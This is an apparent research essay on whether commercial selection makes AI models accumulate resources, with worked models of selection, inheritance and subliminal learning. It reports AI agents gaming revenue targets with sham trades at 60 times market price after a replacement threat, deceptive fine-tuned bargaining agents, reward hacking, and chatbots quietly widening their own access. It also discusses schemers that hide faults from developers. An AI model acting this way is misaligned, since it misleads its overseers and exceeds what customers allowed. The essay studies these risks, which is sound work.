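Lewontin's conditions imply that some trait will spread, but not which one. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, point out that dogs meet the conditions too, and people have bred many of them to be meek and obedient. Whether or not developers resemble dog breeders, the example shows that selection alone does not favour selfishness. For selection to favour gathering resources in commercial models, there must also be a stock of some resource that the model can increase and that raises the developer's measure of success.

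*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes accumulation on a larger scale. Companies have an economic incentive to replace people with AI, and they can use the resulting wealth to influence policy and public opinion in favour of further replacement, which makes them wealthier still. Because this loop runs through companies and governments, it could operate even if no AI system sought power or cared about resources. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios and notes that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. The loop makes the last step of the argument more plausible, because successful firms do get more to invest, but it is not evidence about the behaviour of the models they sell.

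### What different measures reward

Revenue is only one possible measure. In the example, a firm that selects on retention prefers B from the first period, while a firm that selects on revenue per remaining account always prefers A. More generally, the effect of a larger stock depends on what the developer counts:

| Measure | How a larger stock can raise it | What works against accumulation |
|---|---|---|
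| Revenue | More accounts, or more paid use of each | Time taken from paid work, and requests that drive customers away |
| Usage | More users, with more reasons to return | Users' limited time and patience |
| Retention | Saved data and connections make leaving harder | Requests that annoy customers |
| Task success | Data and permissions from earlier tasks help with later ones | Effort that does not help with any task the developer counts |
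| Revenue minus costs | As for revenue | Compute, storage and anything else that the developer pays for |
| Revenue divided by costs | A stock that is very cheap to build and keep | Growth that brings in less per unit of cost |

Usage and task success can conflict. A chatbot that solves a problem in one message gets less usage than one that takes five. The argument that selection favours gathering resources is weakest for task success, because a permission helps only if the model can use it again, and it can't if the developer tests every task in a fresh environment.

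A cost penalty favours frugality, but less when the window is long. Suppose behaviour B also requires extra compute. Over four periods, B keeps its lead if the compute costs at most 0.23 per account per period, and over twelve periods that limit rises to 1.69. The penalty also covers only what the developer pays for. A standing permission or a connected database costs the developer almost nothing to keep, so a model could learn to use little compute while still asking for access at every opportunity.

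How the developer applies the penalty also matters. *AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) had AI agents run 20 simulated vending machines for 180 days, starting with 40,000 yuan, and scored them on net assets (cash plus unexpired stock valued at cost). OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol finished with 309,000 yuan on average and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with 134,000. GPT-6.1 Sol's assets grew 2.9 times as much, but it cost about 80 times as much to run. A developer who divided growth by running costs would choose DeepSeek.

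Subtracting the costs would leave GPT-6.1 Sol far ahead. Its reported efficiency implies that each run cost about $240, which is tiny compared with its lead of 175,000 yuan if the simulated money is counted at face value. Unlike dividing by costs, which favours a cheap model that stays small, subtracting them favours growth as long as the growth covers its cost.

Hoarding can also lose money, as the vending machines show. In one run, Moonshot's Kimi K3 ordered 80 more units of a product although it already had 2,158 unexpired units in the warehouse and had sold none for weeks. The warehouse charged rent on every unit, and unsold stock eventually became worthless. Kimi K3 had the lowest average net assets of the five models, so selection on this score would have disfavoured it.

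Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues (2026) found in *CoffeeBench* that revenue and profit can favour different models. In their simulated coffee trade, each tested model ran a roasting company for 90 days while other AI agents ran its suppliers, customers and rival. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest average revenue, $45,778, and a net income of $14,369. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the highest net income, $15,925, on revenue of $35,560. Each model had only three runs, and the difference in net income is well within the variation between runs.

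A model can also raise revenue without gaining anything useful. In shorter runs, Sugiura and colleagues told both roasters that they would be replaced unless they reached $20,000 in revenue. When GPT-6 Astra ran both companies, they sold each other 30 kg of coffee at about 60 times the market price so that each could record $30,000 in sales. This happened in all three runs with GPT-6 Astra as the rival, all three with Kimi K3.1 Pro and two of three with Gemini 3.8 Flash, but never with Claude Sonnet 5.5, which refused. The pressure came from the prompt, not from selection, but a developer who selected on recorded revenue would have kept the roasters that cheated, even though they had gained no customers.

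### Objections and replies

Clients might stay with behaviour B because a chatbot connected to their database gives better answers, in which case selecting for retention selects for quality. Better quality is probably the usual reason one version of a model keeps more customers than another. But a renewal counts the same whether the client is satisfied or just wants to avoid spending a month moving data to a competitor. Chai's retention tests had the same limitation, because they counted return visits regardless of the user's reason.

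Profit is just as ambiguous. Claude Sonnet 5.5 made its money in the coffee simulation partly by offering farmers an average of 15 per cent less than their asking price. It paid about $4 per kilogram, while other models paid $5 to $7. Sugiura and colleagues conclude that much of its lead was a transfer from the farms rather than new value for the market. Selection on net income would reward this just as it would reward roasting better coffee.

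Selection can favour behaviour that brings in resources even when those resources belong to the firm. If the firm decides which version to copy by the number of client accounts each brings in, behaviour that attracts accounts can spread, even though the chatbot never controls them and the firm can move its clients to another model whenever it likes. Ownership matters more for what the model can do as a result. Permission to read a client's files or make payments gives the model new abilities that it uses itself, whereas money in the firm's bank account does not.

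Customers can also punish a product for cost and overreach. Suppose B's requests for database access drive some clients away at the start. Over four periods, B loses its advantage if more than 2.4 per cent of clients leave. Over twelve, the threshold is 17.8 per cent. B can therefore lose more clients early and keep its advantage in a longer test, but that test also counts later cancellations. If clients discover in the sixth period that the chatbot has been reading files it did not need, a four-period test will miss the resulting cancellations.

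Boudry and Friederich give aviation as an example of competition making a technology safer. Airlines compete partly on their safety records, and costly lawsuits over the 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight helped bankrupt the company. They add that this effect depends on factors like customers' preference for safety, strict regulation and liability laws. A gradual increase in a chatbot's permissions is much harder to notice than a plane crash, and each permission may be useful to the customer who grants it. Customers are therefore more likely to stop a chatbot from accumulating resources when this is annoying or expensive than when it is convenient.

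*Evolvable AI*, by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, distinguishes settings where people impose the selection criteria and control reproduction from open environments where selection arises without people imposing it. They have also objected that even if AI companies select for docility, the platforms and markets that use the models may select for engagement or speed to market. Boudry, replying in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, accepts that this can cause social harm and compares it to tobacco companies making cigarettes as addictive as possible. He denies only that it is blind natural selection, because people still choose the products for profit. The resource argument does not require blind selection. The chatbot firm deliberately chooses B for its revenue, and B's requests for access come with it.

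### Experiments with profit as the score

Several recent benchmarks score AI agents on money without using the scores to produce new agents. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) ranks agents by their final net worth after running a vending machine, counting cash and unsold stock. AutoVend and CoffeeBench follow the same pattern. The models in these tests are given the goal of making money, so the results show how well they plan for profit, not how selection would affect models that don't plan for it.

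Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) came closest to testing the outer loop by itself in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*. They created populations of 20 agents that all used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts. In each of 25 rounds, every agent solved the same arithmetic problem with five-digit numbers. Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 per answer. When an agent went bankrupt, the researchers replaced it with a new one, whose prompt they reworded from that of one of the five most profitable agents. The agents had no memory or feedback and did not know the payment rule, so they could not plan for profit.

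In one market, a wrong answer cost 500. An agent with a probability p of answering correctly therefore earned an average of

100 − 500(1 − p) = 500p − 400

per round, and lost money unless it was right more than 80 per cent of the time. Average accuracy rose from 37 to 94 per cent. In the other market, wrong answers cost nothing but agents paid 1 unit per output token. The typical agent began by using 309 tokens to earn 100 units, which would bankrupt it in five rounds. By the last round, average use had fallen to 160 tokens, and accuracy had collapsed from 37 to 10 per cent. Surviving prompts contained instructions such as "Silence is mandatory".

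Random rewording could have caused some of these changes, so Pilgrim and colleagues also ran populations in which they removed and copied agents at random. Accuracy in these populations rose to 67 per cent and token use to 383, though neither change was statistically significant. Compared with random copying, selection clearly raised accuracy in the first market and lowered both accuracy and token use in the second. Token use in the first market rose from 312 to 443, but not significantly more than under random copying. The results are therefore good evidence that charging for compute reduced token use, but not that free compute increased it.

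Accuracy fell in the second market because agents that wrote less also calculated less carefully. Across all 1,751 agents, token use and accuracy correlated at 0.82. Selecting for one trait therefore changed another, as it did in Ferbach and colleagues' experiment with classes of pictures. Pilgrim and colleagues chose arithmetic because they already expected this correlation, and they tested only one model. They also selected prompts, which are much easier to change than behaviour learned in a model's weights.

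In *Economy of Minds*, Qi, Su and colleagues (2026) selected agents by accumulated wealth. Their agents share one frozen model and bid for the right to take the next step in a task. The winner pays its bid to the agent that took the previous step. For example, if one agent bids 2 to take the first step, and a second bids 5 and finishes the task for a reward of 10, the first gains 3 and the second gains 5. An agent can therefore earn money by leaving the task in a state valuable to others. Between tasks, every agent pays rent. The system removes agents with negative wealth and creates variants of the wealthiest.

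This improved accuracy on a mathematics test from 15.9 per cent to an average of 43.9 per cent, with a best result of 57.0 per cent. Raising the rent, which makes idleness more expensive, lowered the average to between 39 and 42 per cent. Wealth protected agents from removal and helped them reproduce, but they could not use it to buy more control, because each agent's bid was fixed when it joined. The experiment therefore selected for wealth while preventing agents from using their wealth to gain more. Qi and colleagues measured only how well the group performed its tasks.

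Other studies do change a model's weights according to commercial results. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) trains small Qwen and Llama models by reinforcement learning in pricing and trading games, and tests how much a trader gains by deviating from the strategy it learned. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) fine-tunes Llama-3.1-8B on cases that ended the way the company preferred even though the customer was owed a different outcome. Before fine-tuning, the model reached the company's preferred outcome only 10 per cent of the time. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) fine-tunes bargaining agents, reports strategic deception and warns about training agents to maximize financial returns. In Ying and colleagues' *Evolving Deception* (2026), agents instead rewrite their own instructions while competing for contracts, and learn to win more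 of them by misrepresenting their abilities.

These studies concern collusion and deception within a game or negotiation, so they do not test whether agents build up resources for later use. CoffeeBench does include such a resource, because a retailer that keeps an item in stock day after day gains regular customers for it, but the models in CoffeeBench do not change. The agents in Pilgrim and colleagues' market do change, but they have nothing to build up.

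## How strong the selection is and how much a successor inherits

Carlsmith doubts that the outer loop matters much. Researchers who try several learning algorithms and keep the best one, a process known as "grad student descent", add a layer of selection to training. Models whose tendencies help them spread may also come to dominate over time. He accepts that either process could favour long-term optimization, but expects both to be so much weaker than gradient descent that someone estimating the probability of schemers can ignore them.

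Training can make thousands of updates between two releases, so it would soon remove a habit that lowered reward. How much the outer loop can change a habit by itself matters when training neither rewards nor punishes that habit, as with the chatbot's suggestions of database connections.

### How far one choice moves a trait

Animal breeders estimate the effect of selection with the breeder's equation:

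response = heritability × selection differential

The selection differential is how much the chosen parents exceed their generation's average in some trait. Heritability is the share of that lead their offspring keep, and the response is the resulting change in the next generation's average. For AI models, the parent is the winning checkpoint and the offspring are the candidates for the next release.

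Suppose a developer trains 20 candidates and keeps the one that scores highest on a commercial metric. If the scores follow a bell curve, the winner's score is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. If a trait the developer doesn't directly select for, such as how often a chatbot asks for database access, has a correlation of 0.2 with the metric, the winner's expected lead in that trait is 0.2 × 1.87 = 0.37 standard deviations. If the next generation inherits half of that lead (a heritability of 0.5), its average rises by about 0.19 standard deviations.

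At that rate, the trait takes five or six generations to move by one standard deviation, and a standard deviation may be small. For example, if the average candidate asks for access in 5 per cent of conversations and the standard deviation is 1 percentage point, five years of quarterly selection would raise that average to about 8.7 per cent.

A choice among 20 candidates also provides at most log₂ 20 ≈ 4.3 bits of information. Ten years of quarterly choices would provide at most 173 bits, about as many as 22 characters of plain text. Selection on this scale can make an existing behaviour more common, but it could not specify a complicated new strategy. This supports Carlsmith's view, at least for scheming.

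### Noise, luck and exhausted variation

The calculation assumes that the developer measures the metric exactly. Suppose instead that the metric is the renewal rate, that about 80 per cent of clients renew, and that each candidate serves 200 clients. Chance alone then gives each measured rate a standard error of 2.8 percentage points. If the candidates' true rates differ with a standard deviation of only 1 point, noise accounts for eight ninths of the variance in the results. The correlation between the trait and the measured rate falls to a third of its former value, and so does the response:

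| Candidates | Winner's average lead on the metric | Most information in the choice | Trait's shift per generation, exact metric | Trait's shift per generation, 200 clients each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 SD | 1 bit | 0.06 SD | 0.02 SD |
| 5 | 1.16 SD | 2.3 bits | 0.12 SD | 0.04 SD |
| 20 | 1.87 SD | 4.3 bits | 0.19 SD | 0.06 SD |
| 1,000 | 3.24 SD | 10 bits | 0.32 SD | 0.11 SD |

With 1,600 clients per candidate, noise and true differences would contribute equally to the variation in measured results, and selecting the best of 20 candidates would shift the trait by 0.13 standard deviations. Noise is barely a problem for a consumer app with millions of users, but a firm that sells to businesses may not have the 32,000 clients needed to test 20 candidates this way.

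Luck also affects the trait itself. A single winner is only slightly more likely than the others to have the trait, and its other characteristics are mostly accidental. With a heritability of 0.5, these accidents move the next generation's average by about 0.5 standard deviations in a random direction, compared with the 0.19 that selection contributes. The effect of selection grows in proportion to the number of generations, while the random movements grow only with the square root of that number. The two become equal after about seven generations with an exact metric and about 64 with the noisy one, which is 16 years of quarterly releases. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) derives the same pattern for competing types in a population of AI systems. On a logarithmic scale, the type that tends to grow faster gains on its rival in proportion to the number of generations,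 while chance fluctuations grow only with the square root.

Selection also reduces the variation it depends on. If the developer builds every new candidate from the last winner, the candidates may become more alike. If their variation shrank by a tenth each generation, 20 rounds would move the trait by 1.6 of the original standard deviations instead of 3.7, and further rounds could never move it past 1.9. New data and random starting points restore some variation. However, *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) treats natural selection as one case of a more general process that needs variation but cannot work if variation is unbounded.

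### Selecting outputs instead of models

Filtered fine-tuning can choose among millions of outputs. Suppose a firm scores a million transcripts and keeps the best 5 per cent. Their average score is 2.06 standard deviations above the mean, slightly higher than the expected score of the best of 20 models. The larger pool therefore makes selection little stronger in each round, but it almost eliminates the effect of chance on unrelated traits. Across the 50,000 transcripts kept, chance would move the average of such a trait by only about 0.004 standard deviations.

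Filtering transcripts can also act on many behaviours at once. One transcript may survive because the chatbot was tactful and another because it asked for database access, whereas choosing between whole models means keeping or rejecting all of a model's behaviours together. Choosing which 5 per cent of a million transcripts to keep can convey up to 286,000 bits of information, although much of it reflects chance and the details of customers' requests. The model also produces new variations each time it serves customers. The gains can still shrink, as they did after about three generations in the planning experiments by Corrêa and colleagues.

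### Speed against foresight

Hendrycks points out that evolution depends on the number of generations, not the time they take. This favours loops that respond only to early results. Cursor's five-hour cycle allows about 1,750 rounds a year, while a loop that waits 90 days for renewals allows four. If each round multiplies a habit's odds by its relative success, as in filtered fine-tuning, an advantage of 0.1 per cent raises the odds almost sixfold in a year of five-hour rounds. In the chatbot example, the habit that raised renewals from 75 to 85 per cent has an advantage of 13 per cent, but four rounds multiply its odds by only 1.65.

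The fast loop is stronger, but an effect that appears after three months can influence it only if something visible within hours predicts that effect. Even if a firm updated its model every day using conversations from 90 days earlier, a change made today would not affect the training data for three months, so there would still be only four rounds a year that build on one another.

Predicting the outcome can avoid this delay. Carlsmith imagines a supervisor who foresees how many gold coins an action will eventually yield and rewards the model immediately. If the prediction were perfect, the updates could be identical to those made after counting the coins. He excludes such cases from his definition of the incentivized episode, but notes that they are one way to train long-horizon optimizers with short episodes. Similarly, a reward model that predicted 90-day renewals from a single conversation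 could score millions of outputs without waiting. The model being trained would then be optimizing for the prediction, including its mistakes.

Training a general-purpose assistant on predicted renewals months ahead would select strongly for long-term effects. Some companies already estimate how an action will affect a customer's spending over the next year, but Meta and Chai select outputs using predictions of much earlier events. Meta and Chai also run tests over a week or a month, which capture later effects and include enough users to reduce noise, but these tests compare only a few models or methods. No developer has published an account of training a general-purpose assistant this way.

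### What retention means

The heritability of 0.5 was an assumption. Hendrycks considers the retention condition for natural selection satisfied if each generation of AI copies, learns from or is in any way influenced by earlier ones. He cites the Price equation, which describes how the average of a trait z changes between generations:

change in average = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w × Δz)/w̄

Here w is the number of successors a model has, w̄ is its average, and Δz is the difference between a successor and its parent. The covariance term measures selection, and the term with Δz measures changes that arise during copying and later training.

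These terms can have opposite signs. Suppose the candidates request database access in 10 per cent of conversations on average, and the winner in 12 per cent. Selection adds 2 percentage points. If later training cuts the winner's rate by a quarter, to 9 per cent, the successor requests access less often than the original average. It still inherits part of the winner's higher rate, because a successor to an average candidate would have requested access in only 7.5 per cent of conversations. Hendrycks's condition is therefore enough for selection to have some effect, but it does not determine whether the trait will become more common.

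### Continued training of the same weights

A successor inherits the most through its predecessor's weights, and continued training on a model's own preferred outputs can strengthen the inherited traits. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) gave each model one of seven traits, including sycophancy, superstitious optimism and a mystical tone, and tracked that trait over repeated rounds of training. One method was direct preference optimization, which trains a model to make the preferred response in each pair more likely and the rejected one less likely. The preferred responses came from the latest model and the rejected ones from the original model.

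Superstitious optimism and the mystical tone grew stronger in a wide range of settings, sometimes to an extreme, when each round continued from the previous round's weights. When each round restarted from the original model, they grew stronger in only one configuration, and only until the second round. The models that kept their weights between rounds stayed fairly coherent, although their sentences became much shorter.

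This setup resembles a company repeatedly updating one model on its users' preferences, except that the experiment had no users and always treated the newer model's response as the preferred one. It therefore shows how steady pressure in one direction can change inherited weights, but not whether customers exert such pressure.

Roe and colleagues also had fresh copies of the original model imitate their predecessors' responses, and traits usually faded or stayed about the same. With 250 or 1,000 responses per round, the mystical tone remained roughly constant, and given enough initial examples it could last for at least 20 rounds. They repeated four cases in which a trait had grown, ten times each with new random seeds. When they also retrained the model that started the series, none of the repeats reproduced the growth.

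Imitation can therefore preserve a trait without strengthening it. These experiments did not select responses for success, the step that could strengthen a trait in filtered fine-tuning. They also used small datasets and measured each trait with only 12 questions.

### Distillation and hidden signals

Distillation trains a student model to imitate a teacher, often to produce a cheaper model. The student can pick up traits from the teacher that are not apparent in the data, an effect that Cloud and colleagues discovered in 2025 and named subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic experiment. A teacher told to love cats continues sequences of random numbers. The researchers discard any output that contains more than properly formatted numbers, and fine-tune a student on the rest. The student becomes more likely to name cats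 when asked about its favourite animal, although the fine-tuning data contained neither the teacher's instructions nor any mention of animals.

Cloud and colleagues explained the effect by the student and teacher having started from the same weights. A simplified version of their argument uses a teacher whose weights differ from the shared starting point by a small change Δ. For an input x, let J(x) describe how a small change in the weights changes the output. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about J(x)Δ. A student that takes one small gradient step to reduce the squared difference moves its weights in the direction J(x)ᵀJ(x)Δ. To see whether this brings it towards the teacher, take the dot product with Δ:

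Δ · J(x)ᵀJ(x)Δ = |J(x)Δ|² ≥ 0

The result cannot be negative, so imitating the teacher on any input either moves the student towards the teacher's weights or leaves it no further away in that direction. The student can therefore pick up the teacher's preference for cats even if the input is about numbers. If the two started from different weights, the student's J(x) would also be different, and the result could be negative. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) notes that the theory assumes a single step, while real training takes many.

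*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers a more specific explanation based on steering vectors, which are directions that researchers add to a model's internal activity to change its behaviour. Adding the teacher's vector to an untrained model largely reproduces the student's new preference, and removing the vector from the teacher largely prevents the student from acquiring that preference.

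A shared base is not strictly necessary, as Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found with small models from the Pythia and OLMo families. They compared students of biased teachers with control students trained on numbers from unbiased models. The table gives the share of students that named the target animal with a higher probability than every control, and their median gain over matched controls:

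| Teacher and student | Share above every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial weights, same order of training data | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different initial weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| One Pythia and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 points |

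Some of the signal was in how often the teacher used each number. Tang and colleagues generated sequences that matched only these frequencies, with each number chosen independently. These sequences preserved between 40 and 92 per cent of the transfer in Pythia models, but much less in OLMo models.

A shared base mattered less when students learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token instead of its finished text. The preference then passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings, and pairs that shared a base had no consistent advantage. However, excluding animal names from the comparison sharply reduced the effect, so much of the preference may have passed through the teacher's probabilities for those names. According to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), transfer is most consistent within one model family but can also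 cross families when the prompts cover a broad range of meanings. Customer conversations vary much more in meaning than lists of numbers do.

Nief and colleagues consider subliminal learning an artifact of low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. The effect was strongest at intermediate sizes of this addition and disappeared when they trained all the weights. However, Tang and colleagues found it when training all the weights of a much smaller model, so subliminal learning does not require LoRA.

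The effect also depended on the system prompt. In one test by Nief and colleagues, a student model mentioned wolves in 50.4 per cent of responses under the prompt used in training and 12.9 per cent with an empty prompt, compared with 8.9 per cent for the original model. A company that trains and deploys a model under the same system prompt would keep the condition in which the effect was stronger.

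*Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) followed a preference for owls through ten generations of models. Only the original teachers trained on text about owls. Each later model was a fresh copy of the same base, fine-tuned on numbers generated by its predecessor. The original teachers mentioned owls in every test response, the first students in 55.6 per cent and the tenth generation in 21.1 per cent. With an empty system prompt, the tenth generation never mentioned owls, but its internal activity was still shifted in the direction associated with the preference. A developer who saw no sign of an inherited trait in a model's behaviour could therefore wrongly conclude that it had gone.

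The three lineages probably overstate how well such traits last, because Vo and colleagues chose two of them on the basis that their teachers' outputs mostly passed the numbers-only filter. The filter rejected more than 97 per cent of the outputs from some equally biased teachers. On the other hand, the lineages faced no selection in favour of owls.

A rare habit spreads despite losses in copying if its relative success, multiplied by the share that survives, exceeds 1. In the owl lineages, about 86 per cent of the behaviour survived each step between generations one and five, and 93 per cent between five and ten. A habit with the chatbot's 13 per cent advantage would shrink slightly at the lower rate (1.13 × 0.86 ≈ 0.97) and grow slightly at the higher one (1.13 × 0.93 ≈ 1.05). Transcripts that openly show the habit would probably preserve it better than numbers do.

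### Text that users put on the web

A model can also inherit from its predecessors even if its developer doesn't arrange it. According to Corrêa and colleagues, GPT-4's training data included text that users had shared from both GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. They expect future data to include records of agents at work. Users filter code as they do other text, because programmers are more likely to keep a solution that works, especially if it is simple or elegant.

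This channel can pass traits from one company's models to another's, since any developer can train on public text. But that text mixes the outputs of many models with human writing, which should dilute any one model's habits. Roe and colleagues imitated the process on a small scale by having models write documents and training successors on them. Traits grew stronger in only 12 of 270 trials. These trials are weak evidence about full-scale pretraining, which uses vastly more text.

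### When the successor is pretrained afresh

A developer that pretrains a new model discards the old weights, but Hendrycks argues that retention still occurs because developers reuse successful architectures, datasets and training environments. A reused reward model or filtering rule can favour the old model's habits again, even though it does not contain them. For example, if a reward based on predicted renewals reinforced requests for database access in one model, it may do so in the next, provided that the new model sometimes makes such requests.

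Resources the old model helped gather can also outlast it. A client's connected database, stored settings and permissions belong to the account or the product, so the developer can make them available to any successor. The new model may have no tendency to gather resources, but it starts with whatever its predecessor gathered.

| What the developer keeps | Successor built on the same base | Successor pretrained afresh |
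|---|---|---|
| The old model's weights | Nearly every habit at first | Nothing |
| Successful transcripts | Visible habits, and perhaps hidden traits | Visible habits, with hidden traits much less likely |
| The old model as a teacher | Habits it shows, and preferences in its probabilities | The same, where the models' tokens are compatible |
| Reward models and filtering rules | Pressure towards the same habits | Pressure towards the same habits |
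| Customers' accounts, data and permissions | The resources themselves | The resources themselves |

Nobody has measured how much resource-favouring behaviour passes through any of these channels in a commercial model.

### Family trees of public models

Public models have better records of their ancestry. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) analysed 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. They linked fine-tuned models to their parents and compared their metadata, such as licence, language and task. Models from the same family resembled each other more than randomly paired models did.

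Two models fine-tuned from the same parent were usually more similar to each other than to the parent. Random copying errors would produce the opposite pattern, so fine-tuning must tend to change models in similar directions. In the Price equation, these shared changes belong to the term for copying and later training. Between parent and child, licences changed in 15 per cent of cases and tasks in 23 per cent. Child models tended to have more permissive licences and support fewer languages, usually including English. The average parent's description was about twice as long as its child's.

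These facts concern how developers describe their models, which may not match how the models behave. A model's weights also contain evidence of its ancestry. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) found that the distance between two models' weights corresponds to their distance on the family tree. This could help researchers trace inherited behaviour, since more than 60 per cent of models on Hugging Face had no ancestry information.

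### Domestication or wild selection

Hendrycks expects commercial AI to evolve selfish traits because it meets Lewontin's conditions. Boudry and Friederich accept that it may meet them but consider them a bare minimum. They use a framework by the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith to rate evolutionary processes as more or less Darwinian by features such as how accurately traits are copied, whether they pass only from parent to offspring, and how much intelligent agents direct the changes. Several of these features make AI development less Darwinian. Companies borrow ideas from their rivals, so a system can inherit traits from outside its own line of descent, and engineers can replace a whole design instead of altering it slightly.

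Boudry and Friederich suggest domestication as a better comparison. They call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. They note that people decide which models to develop and release, and that GPT-4 does not produce GPT-5 by making altered copies of itself and competing in the wild. People can also reject models that seem deceptive or power-seeking.

Hendrycks sets aside the difference between natural and artificial selection because Lewontin's conditions apply to both. Boudry and Friederich reply that the difference is crucial for predicting which traits will spread, using obedient dogs as an example. But people have also bred dangerous dogs, and an army could likewise select AI systems for lethality while keeping full control of their reproduction, so a domesticated AI system is not necessarily safe.

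This argument is strongest for traits that developers notice and dislike. Darwin also described unconscious selection, in which people favour certain animals without intending to change the breed. A firm that chooses a chatbot by renewals can similarly encourage requests for database access without knowing that they are why clients stay. Hendrycks describes two AIs, one easy to deactivate and the other so integrated into daily operations that removing it would be inconvenient. People are more likely to deactivate the first, whether or not anyone wanted an AI that was hard to remove.

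Boudry and Friederich doubt that selfish systems would have an advantage as long as profit, consumer satisfaction and safety rules select for traits unrelated or opposed to those that blind selection favours. But profit can favour accumulation, because a chatbot that collects accounts and connections may earn more over a long selection window. Boudry and Friederich also argue that deceptive AI could evolve gradually only if each generation became slightly more selfish and developers never responded effectively. Developers would have a reason to respond to a harmful trait, but perhaps not to a habit that brings in revenue and seems useful to each customer.

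Like the other side, Boudry and Friederich would expect dangerous drives to evolve if AI systems copied themselves without human supervision and competed for computing time and money. Such a population might look safe at first. In the model from *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, the mix of AI types does not change immediately when the environment stops favouring the alignment established under human control, so early observations can differ considerably from the mix that selection eventually sustains.

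## Whether selection produces habits or goals

Selection on renewals can favour both a chatbot that suggests database connections out of habit and one that does so to stay in use. It matters which kind selection tends to produce, because the second would also have a reason to hide faults from its developer.

### How a pattern gains influence

Mallen's behavioral selection model, published in December 2025, treats an AI model's behaviour as the combined effect of many cognitive patterns, which are computations that each affect its actions in some contexts. A pattern's influence is how much the AI model's actions depend on it, and a pattern is selected when it gains influence.

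As one possible measure of influence, Mallen suggests disabling a pattern and calculating the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's action probabilities without it and with it. Suppose the chatbot suggests a database connection in 20 per cent of conversations about orders, but would do so in only 5 per cent if researchers disabled one pattern. That pattern's influence in those conversations is

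0.05 × ln(0.05/0.20) + 0.95 × ln(0.95/0.80) ≈ 0.09

If selection later raised the rate to 40 per cent, and disabling the pattern still brought it down to 5 per cent, the pattern's influence would have grown to about 0.33.

Mallen calls a pattern a motivation if it favours actions that the model expects to bring about some outcome X. This definition is very broad, since X could be a company's profits in ten years or a closing bracket after every opening bracket. It depends only on how the model behaves, whether or not the network contains a component resembling a desire. On this definition, habits and goals differ by degree, according to how far X is from the action.

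To estimate how strongly selection favours a motivation, Mallen draws a causal graph that runs from the model's actions to its influence after release, and on to whatever that influence makes possible. In his main example, a coding agent can gain influence only through reward, which it earns by passing tests and scoring well with a reward model. The chatbot firm's renewals add a second route:

- **Training:** action → solved problem and satisfied customer → reward for the conversation → updated weights → influence after release
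- **Renewals:** action → connected database → renewed contracts → revenue in the selection window → the firm keeps the checkpoint → influence after release
- **Consequences:** influence after release → anything the model can then bring about, such as long-run profit or power

Selection favours a motivation if acting on it increases something that leads to influence, even if the motivation doesn't aim at any of the steps along the way. For example, a chatbot might try to collect messages of thanks. Thanks do not cause renewals, but solving problems leads to both thanks and renewals. Selection therefore favours this chatbot as long as solving problems is its best way of earning thanks. It loses that advantage if it discovers that flattery earns thanks more easily and flattery has no effect on renewals.

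Adding renewals to the graph also changes which motivations do best. Versions A and B of the chatbot earned equal rewards per conversation, so a model that cared only about reward would have no reason to behave like B. A model that had B's habit or wanted its checkpoint to survive would still behave like B.

### Three kinds of motivation

Mallen identifies three kinds of motivation that selection can favour as strongly as possible. The first is fitness-seeking, in which a model wants selection itself or something that closely causes it. Redwood Research distinguishes several versions. A reward-seeker wants a high reward in the current episode. A return-seeker cares only about the return on its current action. These two behave identically when a developer gives a single reward at the end of each episode. A deployment influence-seeker wants to be the one doing the work after release, even at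 the expense of reward now.

The second kind is scheming. The third is a kludge, a patchwork of drives and habits that may each be active only in certain contexts. For example, Anthropic researchers trained a model that pursued reward hacks when coding but behaved well in ordinary chats.

In the chatbot example, these motivations might look as follows:

| What the model aims at | Possible behaviour | Must it plan past the episode? |
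|---|---|---|
| Reward for this conversation | Asks for database access when that will help solve the current problem | No |
| Staying in deployment | Encourages connections because it expects connected clients to renew | Yes, at least to the end of the selection window |
| Long-run profit or power | Does the same, and also tries to keep access to payment systems for later use | Yes, with no fixed limit |
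| A patchwork of local aims | Asks for broad permissions at the start of every file task, because such requests have usually come before success | No |

Neither a reward-seeker nor a patchwork of habits has to plan past its episode. But a reward-seeker would raise renewals only by accident, whereas a patchwork can contain habits that raise them. If a myopically trained model behaves in ways that bring benefits months later, habit is therefore the simplest explanation.

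Myopic training does not rule out scheming. According to Redwood Research, the MONA method of Farquhar and colleagues favours return-seekers over reward-seekers, which could make a model safer because seizing control with a single action is nearly impossible. But schemers would do whatever the new training rewarded. Mallen concludes that supervising a model's steps instead of its outcomes does not reduce selection for scheming.

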